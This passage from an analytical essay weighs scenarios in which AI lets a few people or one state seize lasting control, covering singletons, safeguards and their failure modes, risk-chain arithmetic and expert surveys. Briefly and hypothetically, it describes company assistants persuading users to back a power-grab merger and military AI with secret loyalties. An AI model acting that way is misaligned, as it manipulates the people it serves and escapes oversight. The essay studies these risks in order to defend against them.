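In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) calls this result a singleton, which he defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, and it could prevent arms races that separate states cannot. But if one state among many goes wrong, others may overtake it, invade it, take in its refugees or give its citizens an example to follow, none of which could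 happen under a bad singleton. Bostrom thought that good enough surveillance and mind control might make a singleton "perpetually stable".

A world dictatorship would also resolve Caplan's dilemma. It would have no freer rival to keep up with, so it would not have to let future leaders learn about better ways to live. Caplan therefore thought movement towards world government was the greatest political danger.

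No state has come close to this kind of dominance. A country that wanted it would have to overcome other countries' nuclear weapons, which they might use if they saw they were about to lose their independence. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* notes that attempts to conquer large territories have become rare over the past half-century, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows they have not ended. A dictatorship in one country needs much less than a singleton, as North Korea shows, but it remains exposed to its neighbours.

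### Rivals, open models and slow institutions

For now, several companies in more than one country are competing to build the best AI. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind. If a company tried to use its lead to dominate everyone else, its rivals would soon have systems nearly as good.

A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI began to improve itself quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI researchers could bring about a century of technological progress in ten years. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. Whether followers could keep up would depend on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next, which nobody knows. 80,000 Hours accepts that this rapid self-improvement may never happen, or may end quickly and let others catch up.

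Having access to a model also doesn't give someone the computers to run it at scale. Somebody with a good home computer can run one small open model, while a large company can run many thousands of copies of a better one. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies, each as capable as a person, if AI by then used computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

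Citizens could still do a great deal with their own AI. An assistant could read a 900-page security bill overnight and point out the clause that postpones elections. Opposition groups could use it to check official figures and find a lawyer in every town. But most people use assistants from a few large companies. In the merger scenario, when people ask about the plan, the companies' own assistants persuade them that it is good for the country. An open model tested by independent groups would be a better adviser, even if it were slightly less capable.

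Armies and ministries usually take years to adopt new technology, which is another reason to doubt a sudden takeover. During those years, soldiers and officials can still refuse orders, and the public can demand rules. But a government under threat of war might adopt it faster, and slow institutions are also slow to defend themselves. If events had moved ten times faster, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part, thought a decision made within a day would have been much riskier.

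Would-be dictators also have reason to fear their tools. An officer who doubts that the army's AI will obey him is less likely to risk his life relying on it. That doubt offers only temporary protection, because better methods for making AI reliable would remove it.

### Safeguards and how they could go wrong

Forethought and 80,000 Hours recommend many of the same protections. Each of them could fail or create a new danger.

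| Safeguard | What it should prevent | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI to follow the law | Obedience to illegal orders | The ruler changes the law first |
| Independent audits of AI models | Secret loyalties | A developer's systems are too advanced for the auditors to understand |
| Several suppliers of military AI | One person or company controlling the whole army | Different suppliers' systems share the same flaw |
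| Wide access to the best AI | A monopoly on its abilities | More people can use it to make weapons |
| Government oversight of AI companies | A takeover by a company | Officials gain the power to take over themselves |

An AI trained to obey whatever laws were in force would have enforced Hitler's laws, not stopped him. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed his cabinet to make laws without parliament. Storm troopers had intimidated the members, and the police had arrested or driven into hiding all the Communists among them. An AI trained to protect elections and courts might have refused to enforce the new laws, but its makers would have had to decide in advance which constitutional changes were illegitimate, and many people would object to a company making that decision.

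Wide access to the most capable AI could help prevent a few people from taking control, but it could also increase other dangers. If only one organisation had this AI, terrorists could not use it to design a disease, and the organisation would not have to neglect safety to stay ahead of competitors. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether concentrating power would reduce the other risks from AI overall, since organisations could act recklessly while competing to become the only one. A compromise is to share dangerous abilities only with several trusted bodies, such as a legislature and independent auditors, and to share the rest widely.

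International control has a similar drawback. A world agency strong enough to inspect every large data centre might prevent an arms race, but a dictator who captured it would have a powerful surveillance tool. Econlib (2008) quotes Caplan's warning that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes could lead to a worse one. If governments instead agreed by treaty to inspect one another, there would be no single agency to capture, but each government could withdraw more easily.

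80,000 Hours worries that detailed accounts of how to seize power could increase the danger by giving people ideas or convincing rivals to strike first. It therefore prefers work that would be hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency rules.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while taking power. It argues that they are still worth having, partly because even powerful people do not know who would win and so have reason to restrain one another. Timing also matters, because a leader who wants to abolish the safeguards before the machines are ready will still need lawyers to draft the order, officials to carry it out and soldiers to deal with the protests.

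## Judging how seriously to take these scenarios

Safeguards take money and political effort that could go to other problems. How much these scenarios deserve depends partly on arguments that apply to any route to control.

### Large harms and small chances

The simplest argument for taking these scenarios seriously is that the harm could be vast and permanent. People often weigh a danger by multiplying its probability by the loss it would cause. By that rule, a 1% chance of a dictatorship that ruined a billion lives is as bad as the certain ruin of ten million. But the rule also lets an imagined harm outweigh every real problem if the harm is large enough, even if its probability is a made-up one in a billion. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that priorities should also depend on the quality of the evidence, on competing risks and on what people would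 have to neglect.

Some of that evidence comes from partial versions of the scenario. Police in Xinjiang have used linked records to choose people for internment, and facial recognition seems to reduce unrest in Chinese cities. Nobody has comparable evidence that such control would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that permanence must be proved separately, because a society that has not recovered by a certain date may still recover later.

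Waiting to see whether a danger is real is riskier with dictatorship than with most dangers, because a dictator could close the parliament that would have to pass laws against it. Acting early also has risks, since emergency powers meant to prevent an imagined coup could make a real one easier. It therefore makes sense to start with measures that would be worth having anyway, such as requiring police to get a warrant before they buy location data.

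### Nearly eighty years of warnings

No state has yet built the machine that Dubarle described in 1948. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a similar point about warnings that AI will destroy humanity, arguing that people should become more sceptical because the predicted signs, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself, are still missing after 60 years. But it lists the concentration of power among the harms AI already causes, so this argument does little to weaken the fear of control by a few people.

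A long run of false alarms is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened. If it has not happened in n years, the chance that it happens within the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). After 78 years, the chance over the next 25 is 25/104, or 24%. The rule gives the same figure for an alien landing, so this is not a serious forecast. But it shows that a danger is not negligible merely because it has not happened yet.

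The warnings may have failed because of two obstacles Dubarle saw: the huge volume of information and the changing rules of human affairs. The second remains, but computers have largely removed the first, so the failures of the 1950s are poor evidence about the 2030s.

Some warnings may also have failed to come true because people acted on them. In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identity number, in a project called SAFARI. The outcry led to a data-protection law in 1978 and a regulator to enforce it.

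### The arithmetic of chains

Another objection is that the full scenario needs too many things to happen. If it takes five independent steps and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. That figure depends heavily on the number of steps, the probability given to each, and the assumption that they are independent.

The steps are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a country's institutions are equally likely to be weak or strong, and each step has a 90% chance if they are weak and a 10% chance if they are strong. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is now 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30%. Dependence can also lower the total. If the first step alarms the public so much that each later step has only a 30% chance, the total falls to 0.5 × 0.3⁴, or about 0.4%. The safest method is to estimate each step's chance assuming the earlier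 ones have already happened.

Several routes may also lead to the same outcome. If there are four independent routes, each requiring five steps with a 50% chance of success per step, the chance that at least one route succeeds is about 12%. If the routes share their last two steps, the chance is about 10%.

Sienicki and Sienicki give a formula that keeps sudden and gradual routes apart:

P(permanent loss) = p × (1 − Q) + g.

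Here p is the chance of a catastrophe, Q is the chance of avoiding permanent loss after one, and g is the chance of reaching permanent loss without any catastrophe. The paper gives no figures, but if p were 10%, Q 80% and g 3%, the total chance of permanent loss would be 5%. Someone who considered only sudden disasters would get 2%.

A chain may include a step that it does not need. Machines would not have to copy human consciousness, though many people assume they would, because a controller needs only useful answers from them. Removing that step from the original five raises the combined probability from 3% to 6%. If a sceptic had given machine consciousness a 1% chance instead of 50%, removing it would make the combined probability a hundred times larger.

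Sceptics can mislead themselves by dividing a scenario into many steps, which can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all happening. Detail can lead storytellers to overestimate the odds, because it makes a story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although adding a condition can never make an event more likely.

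### Warnings that flatter the sellers

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into warnings. Umbau's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* applies it to newspapers that spread the dramatic claims of an open letter about AI. The term also fits warnings that firms could use personal data in online advertising to control what people buy. Cory Doctorow points out on his blog Pluralistic that Procter & Gamble cut $100 million a year from its online advertising and saw no drop in sales. Cambridge Analytica's critics made the same mistake when they believed its marketing.

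Exaggerated warnings may also help companies. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of human-level AI sustains speculative investment and gives the people who profit from it influence over how societies plan for AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) adds that expensive licensing and compliance rules could protect established laboratories from smaller rivals. If so, badly designed regulation meant to prevent the concentration of power could increase it.

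However, a claim can be both true and good for business. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that talk of catastrophe had caused the AI investment boom. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about catastrophe.

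The best protection against criti-hype is to rely on tests by people who have nothing to sell. Such tests have supported some fears and weakened others. They found that chatbots can change opinions considerably in an open conversation, but that an assistant's secret campaign had almost no effect. Critics of surveillance have a particular reason to be accurate, because exaggeration can help a regime's "panopticon bluff".

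### Whether the future distracts from the present

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk draws people's concern away from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read news items about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or its benefits, or read nothing.

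The catastrophe stories made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. People still considered these present harms more likely than a catastrophe. In one experiment, readers of the catastrophe stories rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the effect did not appear in a larger follow-up.

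These results are about what individuals think, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they don't show whether such stories affect what governments fund and regulate. If a regulator has ten inspectors, any it assigns to a hypothetical robot army are unavailable to investigate a biased welfare program.

The philosopher Huw Price asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present harms to society can make later catastrophes more likely. The case for considering both is especially strong for social control, because the present abuse and the future danger often involve the same system. A future dictator could inherit a database that police use today to follow protesters without a warrant, so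 limiting its use would help people now and later. But work on dangers that are still hypothetical, such as AI heirs for dictators, competes with present needs and has a weaker claim on public money.

### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates and reasons, see each other's, and can then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

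The survey covered 24 risks, and the experts rated the severity of those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. They did this once assuming nobody would take new precautions, and once assuming governments and companies would take cost-effective ones. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for four of the risks rated most severe.

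| Risk | No new precautions | Cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralisation, ranking it second, behind weapons and cyberattacks. One expert called it perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

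The 18% figure covers more than the risk of dictatorship. The category also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a political disaster such as authoritarian lock-in. An expert who expected AI to cause enormous economic losses but no tyranny could still have given a high number.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, but it covers only some of the uncertainty. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher chances than forecasters with good track records do. The average can also hide disagreement. If a fifth of the experts said 70% and the rest said 5%, the average would be 18%.

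The form may have pushed the estimates up. Someone with no idea how to answer might spread the points evenly, which would give catastrophe 20%. Psychologists have found that people lean towards even splits when a form offers fixed categories. The experts did distinguish between risks, so their ranking is probably more informative than the percentages.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated, so the figures can't simply be combined. Without new precautions, 18 of the risks each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If these were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030 would be at least 85%, but they did not estimate that chance.

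### What people disagree about

Some of the disagreement about AI might come from people valuing different things. Koçak, Puranam and Truong tested this in *Why They Disagree* (2026) with 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists to find which premises they disagreed on.

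Of the basic disagreements over whether AI threatens humanity's survival, 40% were about causes and effects and 26% were about forecasts. Only 19% were about present facts and 11% about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves and to fail in ways that leave no second chance.

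Forecasts alone accounted for 48% of the basic disagreements about jobs. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread or go mostly to a few people.

The study covers a single podcast and has no separate category for dictatorship. Still, one of the main disputes about concentrated power is over LeCun's claim that breakthroughs spread quickly, and evidence can help to settle it. Researchers can measure how long rivals take to copy a leading model, or whether police forces that buy AI manage with fewer officers. Other disputes, such as whether a company should be able to refuse an elected government's lawful request, depend on values, and measurement cannot settle them.

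### How quickly institutions change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology" and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit society's transformation more than the machines' abilities will. They see institutions as a source of stability, but one that needs serious reform. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and with those who want to keep existing institutions as they are.

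In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI is "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so it could still change a great deal. In 2026 they and Bommasani also take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research. But they see a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

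Medicine is their example of a limit on change. AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so they would ask how to make testing faster without making it less safe. Some political limits, however, exist to slow people down. A judge who takes a day to consider a search warrant protects the public by delaying the police. Reformers who want faster government would have to decide which delays to keep.

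Kapoor and colleagues make a good case against expecting a sudden takeover. Their argument is less reassuring where the institution adopting AI is already repressive, as the police in Xinjiang were. They also say the most neglected defence against AI's risks is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience is well suited to the problem of lock-in, since a society that can recover is by definition not locked in.

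### Microchips and secret mind control

The fear that a few people could control everyone by computer resembles some well-known conspiracy theories. In a July 2021 YouGov poll for *The Economist*, 20% of American adults said it was definitely or probably true that the government was using covid vaccines to put microchips in people. Other people believe that somebody is controlling their thoughts with implants or beams. In 2006 the psychologist Vaughan Bell and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to assess ten accounts of such mind control from the internet. They judged that the accounts strongly reflected delusions.

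Nobody can dismiss these beliefs just because they involve a secret plot, since MKULTRA was a real one. The microchip theory fails because the chips that vets put in pets have no battery, and a scanner has to come within centimetres to read them. A government that wanted to follow people would also learn far more from their phones.

For the theory to be true, too many people would also have to keep quiet. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016) estimated from exposed plots, including the NSA's mass surveillance, that each person who knows a secret has about a four-in-a-million chance of exposing it in a given year. In his model, a plot involving 500,000 people has a 95% chance of exposure within about three and a half years, while one involving 100 people has a 0.4% chance within ten years.

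Believers can always answer that the doctors who find no chips are part of the plot. The philosopher Brian Keeley pointed out in 1999 that conspiracy theorists often treat evidence against their theory as evidence for it. This protects the theory from refutation, but each new test that finds no chips increases the number of people who would have to be lying.

The serious scenario mostly does not depend on secrecy. China publishes its rules for chatbots, and Moscow advertised the system that its police used to find protesters. The main exception is a secret loyalty in military AI. Grimes's argument is much weaker against that plot than against the microchip theory, because a handful of engineers might be able to carry out the plot. Independent audits are therefore a better protection than waiting for someone involved to reveal it.

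### A test for scenarios

These comparisons suggest four questions to ask about any scenario of control:

1. Who would do it? A named government or company has known aims, resources and rivals, while "the elites" do not.
2. Does the mechanism work? Each step needs its own evidence, at the scale the scenario requires.
3. What evidence would count against it?
4. Why would correction fail? There has to be a reason why courts, voters, rivals or rebels could not stop it or undo it.

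The second and fourth questions come largely from Sienicki and Sienicki, who argue that evidence for one step in a scenario does not support the whole chain of steps, and that a scenario must explain why each barrier would fail.

In one strong scenario, an authoritarian government uses linked records, facial recognition and language models to stop its opponents from organising. Such governments and systems already exist. A better study of Chinese cities could still count against the scenario, since it might find that facial recognition makes no difference to unrest. Abuses are difficult to correct because the journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians who would normally expose them are among the first targets. But this explains only why such a government might last for decades. To last forever, it would also need security forces that never disobey and successors who never change course,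 and no government has either.

A weak scenario is that companies selling brain-reading headsets will soon control what everybody thinks. It has a specific actor, and researchers can test it, but the mechanism does not work. Scalp electrodes decode words poorly even when volunteers cooperate, and no device can implant a chosen belief. Customers could also easily correct the problem by taking the headset off. Even if a government made headsets compulsory, it could not use them to choose anyone's beliefs.
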